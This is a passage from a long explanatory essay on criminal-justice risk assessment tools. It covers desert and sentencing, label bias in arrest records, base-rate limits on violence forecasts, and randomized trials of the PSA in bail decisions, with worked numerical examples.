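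Eric Holder (2014), then US attorney general, made a similar argument in a speech to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. He warned that basing sentences on education, socioeconomic background or neighborhood could worsen unjust disparities, and said that sentences should not depend on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place". But he praised parole boards for using risk assessments, even though parole decisions can also keep someone in prison because of a possible future crime. The best defense of his position is that prisoners can lower some parole scores, whereas they cannot change the neighborhood they came from. Holder wanted prisoners to earn earlier release by completing programs that reduce reoffending.

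### Risk within the range that desert allows

The legal scholar Norval Morris agreed that desert limits punishment, but doubted that it determines an exact sentence. Under his theory, limiting retributivism, desert sets a range of sentences for a crime, and a judge may use other aims, including prevention, to choose within it. In *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016), John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem consider how forecasts could fit into such a system and warn against confusing risk with blame.

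Suppose the older burglar deserves between 24 and 48 months, and the younger one, because of his youth, between 18 and 42. A judge guided by risk could give the older man 24 months and the younger man 42. Each sentence is within the range that man deserves, but the man who is less to blame would serve 75 percent longer. The philosopher Andrew von Hirsch rejected such results because he thought desert also requires comparable punishments for offenders who are equally to blame. The federal parole table allowed differences of this size between prisoners whose crimes were equally serious.

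Some reformers would use forecasts only to shorten sentences. Virginia, for example, used a tool to select the lowest-risk 25 percent of prison-bound drug and property offenders for alternatives to prison. Starr objects that if a state used a tool like Missouri's this way, the jobless 20-year-old could never qualify as low risk, so the leniency would go mainly to people who were better off. Judges who expected a later discount might also start with a longer sentence.

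Starr describes a stricter rule that Monahan suggested in 2006, under which a tool used at sentencing should count only risk factors that also bear on blame, namely past and present crimes. Both burglars would then have the same score, and the judge could still be lenient to the younger one. Forecasts would be less accurate without age, but that loss seems worth accepting when deciding how long someone spends in prison.

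Another common reply is that judges already assess risk routinely, often by intuition, and a formula at least makes the prediction explicit. Slobogin has defended risk assessment partly on this ground, and the commentary to the revised Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal law, makes the same point. Yoav Sapir, in *Against Prevention?*, adds that objections drawn from the theory of punishment apply equally to clinicians' predictions. Someone who rejects a formula because using it means punishing people for future crimes can't consistently prefer a judge's intuitive prediction of those crimes.

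Starr doubts that scores simply replace hunches. She gave 83 criminal law students two cases involving the theft of $100,000 worth of jewelry. Robert was a married, college-educated executive who stole from his company's stores over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was an unemployed 21-year-old dropout with an alcohol problem who grabbed jewelry from an open display case on impulse. About half the students also saw risk ratings, which were low for Robert and moderate to high for William.

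| | Students without risk ratings | Students with risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentence for Robert | 17 | 8 |
| Same sentence for both | 13 | 9 |
| Longer sentence for William | 13 | 23 |

The ratings lengthened William's sentence by about 20 months relative to Robert's, although all the students had the same facts about both men. This suggests that the ratings led students to weigh risk more and blame less. The experiment was small, and experienced judges may be harder to sway.

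### When prediction could increase crime

In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt questions whether forecasts reduce crime. His argument is easiest to see in police profiling. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains, police have limited resources, so searching one group more means searching everyone else less. Those others are then less likely to be caught and may commit more crimes.

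Whether total crime rises depends on each group's elasticity, which is the percentage by which offending falls when searches rise by 1 percent. In an invented city, police move 50 searches from one group to another with a higher rate of offending:

| | Profiled group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Offenders | 1,000 (10%) | 2,000 (4%) |
| Searches before | 100 | 500 |
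| Searches after | 150 | 450 |

If both groups have an elasticity of 0.2, the 50 percent increase in searches reduces the number of offenders in the profiled group by 10 percent, or 100. The 10 percent decrease in searches in the rest of the city increases the number of offenders there by 2 percent, or 40, so the city has 60 fewer offenders overall. But if the profiled group's elasticity is only 0.05 and the other group's is still 0.2, the profiled group has 25 fewer offenders and the city's total rises by 15. In a passage that the sociologist Peter Moskos quotes, Harcourt writes that profiling will probably increase crime if the profiled group is less responsive to policing. But in this city, crime would increase only if the profiled group's elasticity were below 0.08, or two-fifths of the other group's.

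Profiling would also deepen disparity. If police search people at random within each group and offending does not change, the shift raises the number of offenders caught in the profiled group from 10 to 15 and lowers the number caught elsewhere from 20 to 18. The profiled group's share of those caught rises from 33 to 45 percent, although it has only a third of the city's offenders. Harcourt expects risk scores to worsen racial disparities in prison too, because they rely heavily on criminal history, which is closely correlated with race.

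The effect on crime is hard to test. *Against Prediction* acknowledges that police search data do not measure elasticity or how often different groups offend, and Moskos finds the argument more intriguing as theory than as practice. The argument is probably weaker for sentencing than for searches. A prison term keeps someone from committing crimes outside while it lasts, so shifting prison time toward higher-risk people has a benefit that shifting searches toward them does not.

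### Group rates and individual forecasts

A more sweeping objection is that a group's rate gives no information about any one person in it. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke tried to show this statistically in 2007. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 35 percent of 116 people committed further violence. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 44 percent for the group and 3 to 91 percent for an individual. They concluded that the tool's results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

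Both intervals came from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of people who reoffended, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the formula gives an interval of 27 to 44 percent. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated the interval for an individual by keeping p at 0.35 and setting n to 1.

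Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show that the second calculation, which sets the sample size n to 1, makes no sense because 35 percent of a one-person sample cannot have reoffended. The formula is also inaccurate for tiny samples. If the true risk is 20 percent and n is 1, an interval labeled 95 percent contains the true risk only 80 percent of the time. More fundamentally, the formula still estimates the rate for the group, whatever the value of n.

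Imrey and Dawid distinguish an individualized risk, which is the rate among people with the same score, from an individual risk, which belongs to one person and may differ from that rate. A large enough sample can make the estimate of an individualized risk as precise as needed. If 13,000 of 100,000 people reoffend, the interval around the 13 percent estimate runs from 12.8 to 13.2 percent. But ordinary follow-up data can't provide any interval for an individual risk.

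Their proof compares two populations. In one, everyone has a 60 percent risk of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and 40 percent are certain not to. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 48 percent, and the chance that neither does is 16 percent. With one outcome per person, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine by counting attacks over many weeks, but a court can't repeatedly release the same person to see how often he becomes violent.

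A clinician or a judge has no better access to individual risk than a statistician. Imrey and Dawid point out that if courts required a narrow interval for an individual's risk, they would have to give up every kind of risk assessment. Group rates can still guide a single decision. Grove and Meehl gave the example of someone forced to play Russian roulette once, who would obviously choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five.

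Starr replies that the number of bullets is the only fact that matters in Russian roulette, whereas risk tools leave most of the variation between people unexplained. In her simulated sample of 400 people, women's average height was estimated at between 64.5 and 65.3 inches, but the predicted range for the next woman was 59.5 to 70.3. Starr also argues that a real difference between groups can be too weak to justify treating individuals differently. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at a younger age than men. Police had arrested 2 percent of young men and 0.18 percent of young women for drunk driving, and the Court found that gap too small to justify the law. Wisconsin's supreme court took a milder approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), allowing COMPAS scores at sentencing with a warning that they rely on group data.

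Starr's argument is better than the argument from wide intervals, but it leaves open what treating someone as an individual requires. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *We Are All Different*, suggests that it means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. A judge who ignored a burglar's recent paralysis because the score sheet had no box for it would not meet this standard, but adding the criminal records of the burglar's parents to the sheet could bring the judge closer to it.

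Benjamin Eidelson sets a stricter standard in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), under which officials must give reasonable weight to the choices a person has made and respect his ability to choose differently in future. The 19-year-old's earlier theft was his choice, unlike his sex or his father's prison record. This standard captures Starr and Tonry's concerns while still allowing forecasts based mainly on a person's own conduct.

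### Bail, supervision and services

Desert matters most in deciding the length of a sentence, because the state presents the sentence as punishment for a crime. Before trial, no court has found the defendant guilty, so there is no established blame to compare. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court held that detaining dangerous defendants before trial was regulation rather than punishment. A forecast is therefore relevant to bail in a way it may not be to a sentence. But a detained defendant still goes to jail, and someone who may be innocent has at least as much reason as a convicted burglar to object to losing months of freedom because of his age.

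Starr thinks risk is arguably the only legitimate consideration in parole decisions, since the sentencing judge has already taken desert into account. She still opposes predictors based on poverty, and would have parole boards consider what prisoners have done to improve their prospects, such as job training. She finds risk scores easier to defend when probation and parole departments use them to set conditions of supervision. These conditions can be a serious burden, and breaking them can lead to prison, but the stakes are usually lower than at the original sentencing.

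Desert matters least when a department allocates services. Suppose both burglars are on probation and a job-training program has one place left. The younger man's unemployment should not lengthen his sentence, but it is a good reason to offer him training. A high risk score is a weaker reason. As Starr points out, risk scores estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, but officials need to know how much their decision would change that likelihood. If training would cut the younger man's risk from 60 percent to 55 percent and the older man's from 40 percent to 25 percent, giving the place to the older man would reduce the risk of reoffending by three times as much.

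## What arrest records can support

An estimate of how much training would lower a man's risk has to come from past cases, where "reoffending" usually means being arrested again. Arrests also determine whether a prediction set counts as correct, how large each race's error rates are, and where a man ranks among offenders of his own race. These measures are useful only if the same arrest record means roughly the same thing for everyone who has it, and if arrest records contain enough information about later crime to act on.

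### Same conduct, different records

Suppose three men commit offenses at a steady rate. An offense leads to an arrest 10% of the time in a lightly policed district and 30% of the time in a heavily policed one.

| | Offenses in five years | Offenses leading to arrest | Expected prior arrests | Chance of an arrest next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, lightly policed | 10 | 10% | 1 | 19% |
| Ben, heavily policed | 10 | 30% | 3 | 51% |
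| Carl, lightly policed | 30 | 10% | 3 | 47% |

Adam and Ben behave alike, but Ben has three times as many prior arrests. Carl has the same number of prior arrests as Ben but commits three times as many offenses.

The last column illustrates label bias, a systematic difference between the outcome that analysts record (the "label") and the one that officials care about. Ben's 51 percent is a correct forecast of arrest but a misleading forecast of crime, because Adam, whose forecast is 19 percent, will commit just as many offenses.

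Prior arrests have a separate fault, called predictor bias. Suppose a county could observe every later offense and trained its tool to predict those instead of arrests. If prior arrests were the only predictor, the tool would still give Ben and Carl the same forecast. If the county had equal numbers of men like Ben and men like Carl, the tool would predict four offenses a year for each, although Ben will commit two and Carl six.

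Ordinary validation can't reveal either fault, because it checks forecasts against more arrest data. A tool that gave Ben and Carl a 49 percent risk would look well calibrated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that validation studies often pay too little attention to how outcomes get recorded.

The evidence of label bias is strong for minor crime. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, gives the example of marijuana, which Black and White Americans use at about the same rate, although the police have arrested Black people for it much more often.

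### Arrests for violence

Many researchers therefore prefer to test tools against arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys also roughly matches that of people arrested. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this practice using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or White.

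| Crime | Led to arrest, White offenders | Led to arrest, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The second column is lower throughout, though only slightly for murder and rape. It would be higher if police arrested Black offenders more readily for every kind of crime.

Much of the gap for assault comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders. This largely explains the statewide gap of 20 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort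 into investigating crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also record crimes differently, and some places require an arrest in domestic violence cases.

A tool trained on data from the whole state could underestimate risk in Memphis because the arrest rate there is low. For simple assault, label bias would therefore make many Black offenders look safer than they are, whereas for marijuana it makes them look riskier. A county that lowered every Black defendant's score to offset over-policing could make the error for assault worse.

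The chance of arrest also depends on the type of crime. Across all incidents in the 16 states, about a quarter of rapes and half of aggravated assaults led to an arrest. If one man is as likely to commit a rape as another is to commit an aggravated assault, a tool trained on arrests could rate the first man about half as risky as the second.

Police files also omit crimes that nobody reports. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) estimated these missing crimes using the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which a national sample of households report what crimes they have suffered and whether the police found out. They first estimated how likely a crime was to reach the police, given details such as its type, the weapon, any injury and the ages and races of those involved. They then weighted each crime in police files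 by the inverse of that likelihood. If crimes of a certain kind reach the police 40 percent of the time, for example, each one on file counts as 2.5 crimes.

By one estimate, about half of violent offenses become known to the police and one in five leads to an arrest. Crimes by Black offenders were slightly more likely to become known to the police but less likely to lead to an arrest. Most racial differences were small after adjusting for the details of the crimes. The exception was robbery, for which White offenders were still more likely to be arrested.

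These results depend on the assumption that crimes with the same recorded details are equally likely to reach the police in both datasets. The 2021 study also found that the estimated effect of race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents went into the analysis. Neither study can identify wrongful arrests. The method works mainly for violent crime, because burglary victims often don't see the burglar.

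Researchers can also ask offenders what they have done and compare the answers with their arrests. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 1970s survey of inmates and a long-term study of serious juvenile offenders. Researchers found no racial disparities in arrest in either. Mayson cites studies with the opposite result. In one, young people's contact with the police in three cities differed substantially by race, even after researchers accounted for the offending they reported. In another, differences in young people's delinquency did not explain racial gaps in arrest, but the racial makeup of their neighborhoods did. The samples may explain the disagreement, since ordinary teenagers mostly commit minor offenses, for which police have more discretion.

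Arrest seems to be a fairly good measure for comparing racial groups on serious violence, at least on average, but a poor one for comparing cities or types of crime. Forecasting only violent arrests does not fix problems with a tool's predictors, which may still include prior drug arrests.

### When another predictor makes forecasts worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding a predictor can make a tool worse when it learns from arrests but officials want to know about crime. Developers often assume that an extra predictor can only help, because the tool will give it little weight if it is useless.

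For example, if the tool also used Ben's and Carl's districts, it could correctly predict that Ben is more likely to be arrested. But Ben is the less active offender, since his three arrests came from only 10 offenses and Carl's came from 30. Adding the districts would therefore improve the tool's forecast of arrest but worsen its forecast of crime.

The researchers prove a general version. Let X be the predictors already in use, Z the additional one, Y actual reoffending and Ŷ the forecast of arrest from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the average squared error, as a forecast of actual reoffending, by

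E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first term measures how much Z changes the forecasts for people with the same X. The second measures how closely those changes track actual reoffending. If the result is positive, Z makes the forecasts worse.

In an invented county, half of the people with a certain record live in heavily policed districts, where police rearrest 40 percent of them. In the other districts, they rearrest 30 percent. Actual reoffending is nearly equal:

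| | Actually reoffend | Forecast without district | Forecast with district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 52% | 35% | 40% |
| Lightly policed | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| Average squared error | | 0.0257 | 0.0272 |

All the forecasts are too low, because many offenses never lead to an arrest. Adding the district as an input makes the forecasts more accurate for one group but reduces accuracy by more for the other. It would reduce the overall error only if actual reoffending in the heavily policed districts were higher by more than 5 points, which is half the gap in arrests.

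Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether adding a person's area to a risk model improves its predictions, using 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending, varying the link between heavily policed areas and crime among people of the same age and record. A model with only age and prior arrests predicted reoffending better when people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same record. A model that also included area predicted better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Before adding a predictor such as area, a developer would therefore need to know how it relates to actual reoffending among otherwise similar people, which the simulation cannot establish for any real county.

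Medical data allowed a test with a better measure of the true outcome. Hospitals choose patients for extra care by forecasting their future costs, although the hospitals' real concern is illness. Of two models, the one that left out past costs and demographic data identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

There is some direct evidence that location affects arrests in this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Another study used the movement of mobile phones to measure speeding and found that drivers in some neighborhoods got more tickets for the same amount of speeding. More information would still help if the errors in arrest records were purely random.

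### Mayson's reply

Mayson argues that dropping formulas that depend on such records would not stop past inequality from being carried forward, because every prediction, human or statistical, uses the past as a guide to the future. A judge who reads a rap sheet relies on the same arrests as the formula, and can't easily explain how much weight they got. In her view, rejecting algorithms would therefore make the inequality harder to see.

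Mayson distinguishes two causes of racial disparity in forecasts. One is distortion, as when police arrest one group more often for the same conduct. Officials should then find an outcome that better represents the crime they want to prevent. If they can't, Mayson thinks they have no basis for predicting that crime, and should not fall back on "any arrest" just because it is easier to count.

The other cause is a real difference in offending. Mayson attributes such differences to segregation and poverty, not to anything innate. A tool altered to ignore these differences would miss more crimes by members of the higher-rate group, and most of the victims would belong to the same group.

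It is often unclear which cause is responsible. Mayson argues that adjusting a tool to produce equal results without knowing the true rates of offending only makes it reflect conditions that nobody has shown to exist. This objection applies to optimal transport, which Berk and colleagues offer as an answer to complaints of "bias in, bias out".

Mayson also writes that, for the purpose of risk assessment, two people are similarly situated if they have the same statistical risk. She rejects later conduct, the standard that supporters of equal error rates use, because nobody knows it when the decision is made. But her account still has to specify which risk matters. Adam and Ben have the same risk of committing a crime but very different risks of arrest. By her standard, officials can treat equal scores as equal risk only when arrests represent the crime in question fairly well. Arrests for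 serious violence may do so well enough for comparisons between races, but arrests for any offense, which one of the PSA's scales forecasts, probably don't.

Mayson's case against returning to unaided judgment is strong, but it does not show that judges must repeat the distortion to the same degree. Unlike a formula that only counts arrests, a judge can ask why a man has three arrests, and may discount them on learning that all three were for loitering on the same corner. She proposes answering high risk with support more often than with restraint, which would make distorted forecasts less harmful.

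### How often a forecast of violence is right

Even an undistorted record may contain too little information. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how informative a tool must be before a "high risk of violence" label is usually right. In most American jurisdictions, police arrest only 2 to 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial.

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio (LR) again, this time dividing the share flagged among people with a later violent arrest by the share flagged among everyone else. With a base rate of π, the positive predictive value is

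PPV = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × 1/LR)

Suppose 3 percent of 10,000 defendants, or 300 people, will have a violent arrest. A tool that flags 40 percent of those 300 and 10 percent of the other 9,700 has a likelihood ratio of 4. It flags 120 people who will have a violent arrest and 970 who won't, so only 11 percent of its 1,090 flags are right. If judges detained everyone flagged, they would jail about nine people for each violent arrest they prevented.

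Rearranging the formula gives the likelihood ratio a tool needs:

| Base rate | LR needed for a quarter of flags to be right | LR needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. COMPAS's "high risk" label for violence had a ratio of 4.3 in Broward County, where the base rate in the data was 17.3 percent and 47 percent of the labels were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, only 12 percent would be correct. The AUC stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, so it does not show this problem. The limit that a low base rate places on the share of correct labels follows from Bayes' theorem, so it applies equally to a judge's intuitive predictions.

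Recalibration, which adjusts scores until they match observed rates, would make the label more accurate. If a tool gave all 1,090 flagged people a 50 percent risk, analysts could change it to 11 percent. But standard methods keep people in the same order of risk, so if the cut-off is moved to match, the tool still flags the same 1,090 people, including 970 by mistake, and the likelihood ratio is still 4. A county could raise the ratio with a stricter cut-off, but it would then flag few people and miss most of those who are later arrested for violence.

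How troubling 11 percent is depends on the decision. Pollanen draws an analogy to the "more likely than not" standard of civil courts, but it is a loose one, because a court can be very confident that a defendant has an 11 percent risk. The harder question is whether that risk justifies jail. Officials who would jail five people to prevent one violent crime need a risk of at least 20 percent, so this flag would not meet even their threshold. It would still be useful for choosing whom to offer help, since flagged people have nearly four times the average risk.

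The base rate is also uncertain, because judges may already have jailed the most dangerous defendants. Pollanen replies that even doubling the base rate to 6 percent would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16.

Unrecorded crime could matter more. If only one violent offense in five leads to an arrest, the share of defendants who commit one must be higher than the share arrested. If that share were 10 percent and the likelihood ratio were still 4, 31 percent of flagged defendants would commit a violent offense, though only 11 percent, or one in nine, would be arrested for one. The formula would still hold, but nobody knows whether the likelihood ratio would be the same for unrecorded crimes.

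### Heavier policing and weaker evidence

Pollanen also models how policing could make flags less reliable for one group even if both groups offend equally. The tool counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as a prior arrest or a pending charge, and flags anyone with enough of them. In both groups, 3 percent of people will be violent, and those people are equally likely to have each marker. Heavier policing gives more markers only to people who will not be violent:

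| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each marker among people who will not be violent | 15% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Share of violent people flagged | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

The chance of a marker is a little over twice as high in the more policed group, but the false positive rate is 13 times as high because each extra marker multiplies the gap. For example, a tool with a simpler rule that flagged only people with three independent markers would flag 0.15³ of the nonviolent people in the first group, or 0.3 percent, and 0.35³ in the second, or 4.3 percent.

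The result depends heavily on the assumption that policing adds markers only to nonviolent people, but officers who make more stops also catch more violent people. Pollanen tests a mild version of this effect, in which violent people in the more policed group have each marker 75 percent of the time instead of 68. The share of flags that are correct is then about five times as high in the less policed group as in the more policed group, instead of six times.

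Heavier policing makes records less informative only where it adds proportionally more markers to people who will not be violent. Suppose it doubled the share of people with a marker in both groups, from 12 to 24 percent of those who will be violent and from 3 to 6 percent of the rest. The marker's likelihood ratio would still be 4. If police used the extra effort mainly to solve violent crimes, records could become more informative. A disproportionate increase among people who will not be violent is plausible for street stops and drug arrests. It is less plausible for violence arrests, since Fogliato and colleagues found that police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders had more officers per resident but lower arrest rates.

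The 11 percent figure applies to one cut-off, so it is not a true ceiling for the more policed group. The theorem compares the best ratio each group can reach, and its simplest version assumes independent markers. In that version, flagging only people with all ten markers would be right about 96 percent of the time even in the more policed group, but it would catch only 2 percent of violent people. Real markers overlap, since someone with many arrests usually has many convictions too, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent markers would.

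Pollanen compares the model with COMPAS data, in which Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as White defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. The pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if the difference in records came entirely from behavior, so it is not evidence about policing.

### Data that could settle the question

To find out whether an arrest record means the same thing everywhere, researchers would have to compare people with the same profile in heavily and lightly policed places and count their later offenses, including those that led to no arrest. If people in the heavily policed places committed fewer offenses, a county would have grounds to discount their arrests because of where they live, whatever their race. If both groups committed about the same number, discounting those arrests would make the forecast worse.

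Researchers can't make this comparison with existing data. They can't link the national victim survey to the police incident files. Those files also don't identify offenders, so researchers can't tell whether two incidents involved the same person. An anonymous code for each offender would solve this second problem, but only for crimes known to the police.

Linking arrest records to long-term surveys that ask people about their own offending would come closer. Most existing surveys of this kind follow young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, so their results may not apply to a 40-year-old man in Memphis. People also hide offenses, and the comparison would fail if people in one kind of neighborhood hid more of them than people in another. Researchers could partly check for this by asking people about arrests already on file.

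A county would not need to survey its whole caseload this way. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a tool could still show which predictors improve forecasts of actual crime. Measuring how often people flagged for violence go on to commit it would take a much larger sample, because violence is rare. If 3 percent of people were violent, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 of them.

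## Whether scores make decisions more alike

A risk assessment tool can lead to similar treatment of people with similar profiles only if officials act on its forecasts in the same way for everyone. A probation department can arrange this fairly easily, because its managers can set a level of supervision for each forecast and assign people accordingly. Judges usually receive scores as advice, which they follow more often for some people than for others.

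### A department that followed its forecasts

The probation department that Kuchibhotla and Berk studied relaxed its supervision of low-risk people after a randomized trial in Philadelphia in 2007 and 2008. A random forest model had classified 1,559 offenders as low-risk. Half of them, chosen at random, stayed under standard supervision, and the rest went to officers whose caseloads had risen from about 150 people to 400. Office visits in the second group fell from 4.5 a year to 2.4, and officers tested for drugs only if a court had ordered it.

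After a year, police had rearrested nearly the same share of each group. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment*, a summary from the US Justice Department, also reports no significant difference in how soon people were rearrested or how many were incarcerated again. With about 780 people in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

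The department extended light supervision to everyone forecast not to be arrested and spent the savings on closer supervision of people forecast to be rearrested. The trial had not included the second group, so it gave no evidence that closer supervision would help.

The trial tested whether light supervision was safe. It did not test whether the tool made officers more consistent. But the new policy left officers less room to differ from one another, because the forecast determined which caseload a person joined, and an officer with 400 people has little time to single anyone out. Officers could still choose how many missed appointments to overlook.

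### Kentucky's recommendations

Judges in Kentucky were free to ignore defendants' risk scores, which predicted the chance of a new arrest or a missed court date. Until June 2011, judges saw these scores without a recommendation. The state then began recommending release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, and made no recommendation for those with high scores. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of the scores.

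The forecasts stayed the same, so the recommendations gave judges no new information about risk. Yet decisions without money bail became 10 to 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a violent crime, while a judge who ignores one takes more of the blame. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that the recommendation works as a reminder.

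*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, suggests that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions before trial. If so, a high score may count against one defendant while a low score does not help another.

Kentucky's recommendations also widened the racial gap. Among defendants with identical scores, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendations. An invented example with two judges, who each see 1,000 defendants with the same moderate score, shows how this can happen:

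| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 |
| Released without money bail, before | 25% | 25% |
| Released without money bail, after | 45% | 30% |

Before the change, defendants of both races have a 25 percent chance of avoiding money bail. Afterward, the chance is about 40 percent for White defendants and 32.5 percent for Black defendants, even though neither judge treats the races differently. The overall rate rises by half, as it did in Kentucky. But the two judges' rates for people with this score, which used to be identical, now differ by 15 percentage points.

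Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky reform before Albright, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was White and higher risk when the defendant was Black. If so, individual judges were treating defendants with the same risk label differently by race. Albright's data suggest that this accounts for less of the gap than differences between judges do. Telling judges to ignore race would not close a gap that arises because some courts follow the recommendations and others do not.

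### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Kentucky's judges may have changed their decisions for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, so the best evidence comes from trials that randomize whether a judge sees a score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court numbered cases as they arrived, and an essentially random procedure determined whether the judge saw the PSA (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyzed 1,891 of the cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

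*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from a larger trial in four Utah counties. Judges made the initial bail decision from a paper file, without a hearing. The file contained the charges and a short sworn statement, usually from the arresting officer. For a random half of defendants, it also contained the PSA.

The published counts show how often judges did what the PSA recommended. "Release" here means release without cash bail:

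| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released when the PSA recommended release | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Not released when the PSA recommended against release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Agreed with the PSA overall | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations by about 6 percentage points in both Dane County and Utah. In Dane County, where the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, the share of people released stayed at about 75 percent. In Utah, where the recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions, the share released rose from 18 to 24 percent.

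A small move toward a recommendation can make decisions less alike. If judges release a share p of the people with the same recommendation, the chance that two of those people get the same decision is

p² + (1 − p)²

Two people with a release recommendation are least likely to get the same decision when judges release half of the people with that recommendation. In Utah, the PSA raised the release rate for this group from 20 to 28 percent, which lowered the chance that two of them got the same decision from 68 to 60 percent. The rate would have had to pass 80 percent before these decisions became more alike than they were without the PSA. In Dane County, where the judge already accepted most release recommendations, the chance rose from 75 to 80 percent.

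These figures show that increased agreement with a tool is not evidence of more equal treatment. They don't prove that Utah's judges became more arbitrary, because a release recommendation covers people with a range of scores and charges, and the extra releases may have gone to those with the lowest risk.

The final results from Dane County show little benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly in the recommended direction. Among people who scored 5 for new arrests, for example, 45 percent were released without cash bail when officials saw the PSA, compared with 58 percent when they did not. But 28 percent of people in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group had a new arrest or citation before their cases ended, a difference that could easily be due to chance.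 The PSA also had no significant effect on violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that it did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate risks well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at similar rates. Officials may have read more into a score of 5 than the local data supported, because a six-step scale suggests clear differences between the steps. The other is that bail rarely changes behavior. By their estimate, only about 5 percent of people would misbehave if released on a promise to return but not if they had to post a small cash bail.

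Utah's results so far look similar. The published rates combine to a two-year rearrest rate of about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could also be due to chance. Imai and colleagues argue that whether the PSA improved decisions depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail. Like Starr, they also object that a risk score does not measure how much a decision would change someone's behavior, so two defendants with equal scores may not be similarly situated.

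Neither trial has yet shown whether judges' decisions became more alike. The Dane County analysis published in 2020 covered a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out, so it could not measure differences between judges.

### Whose recommendations judges override

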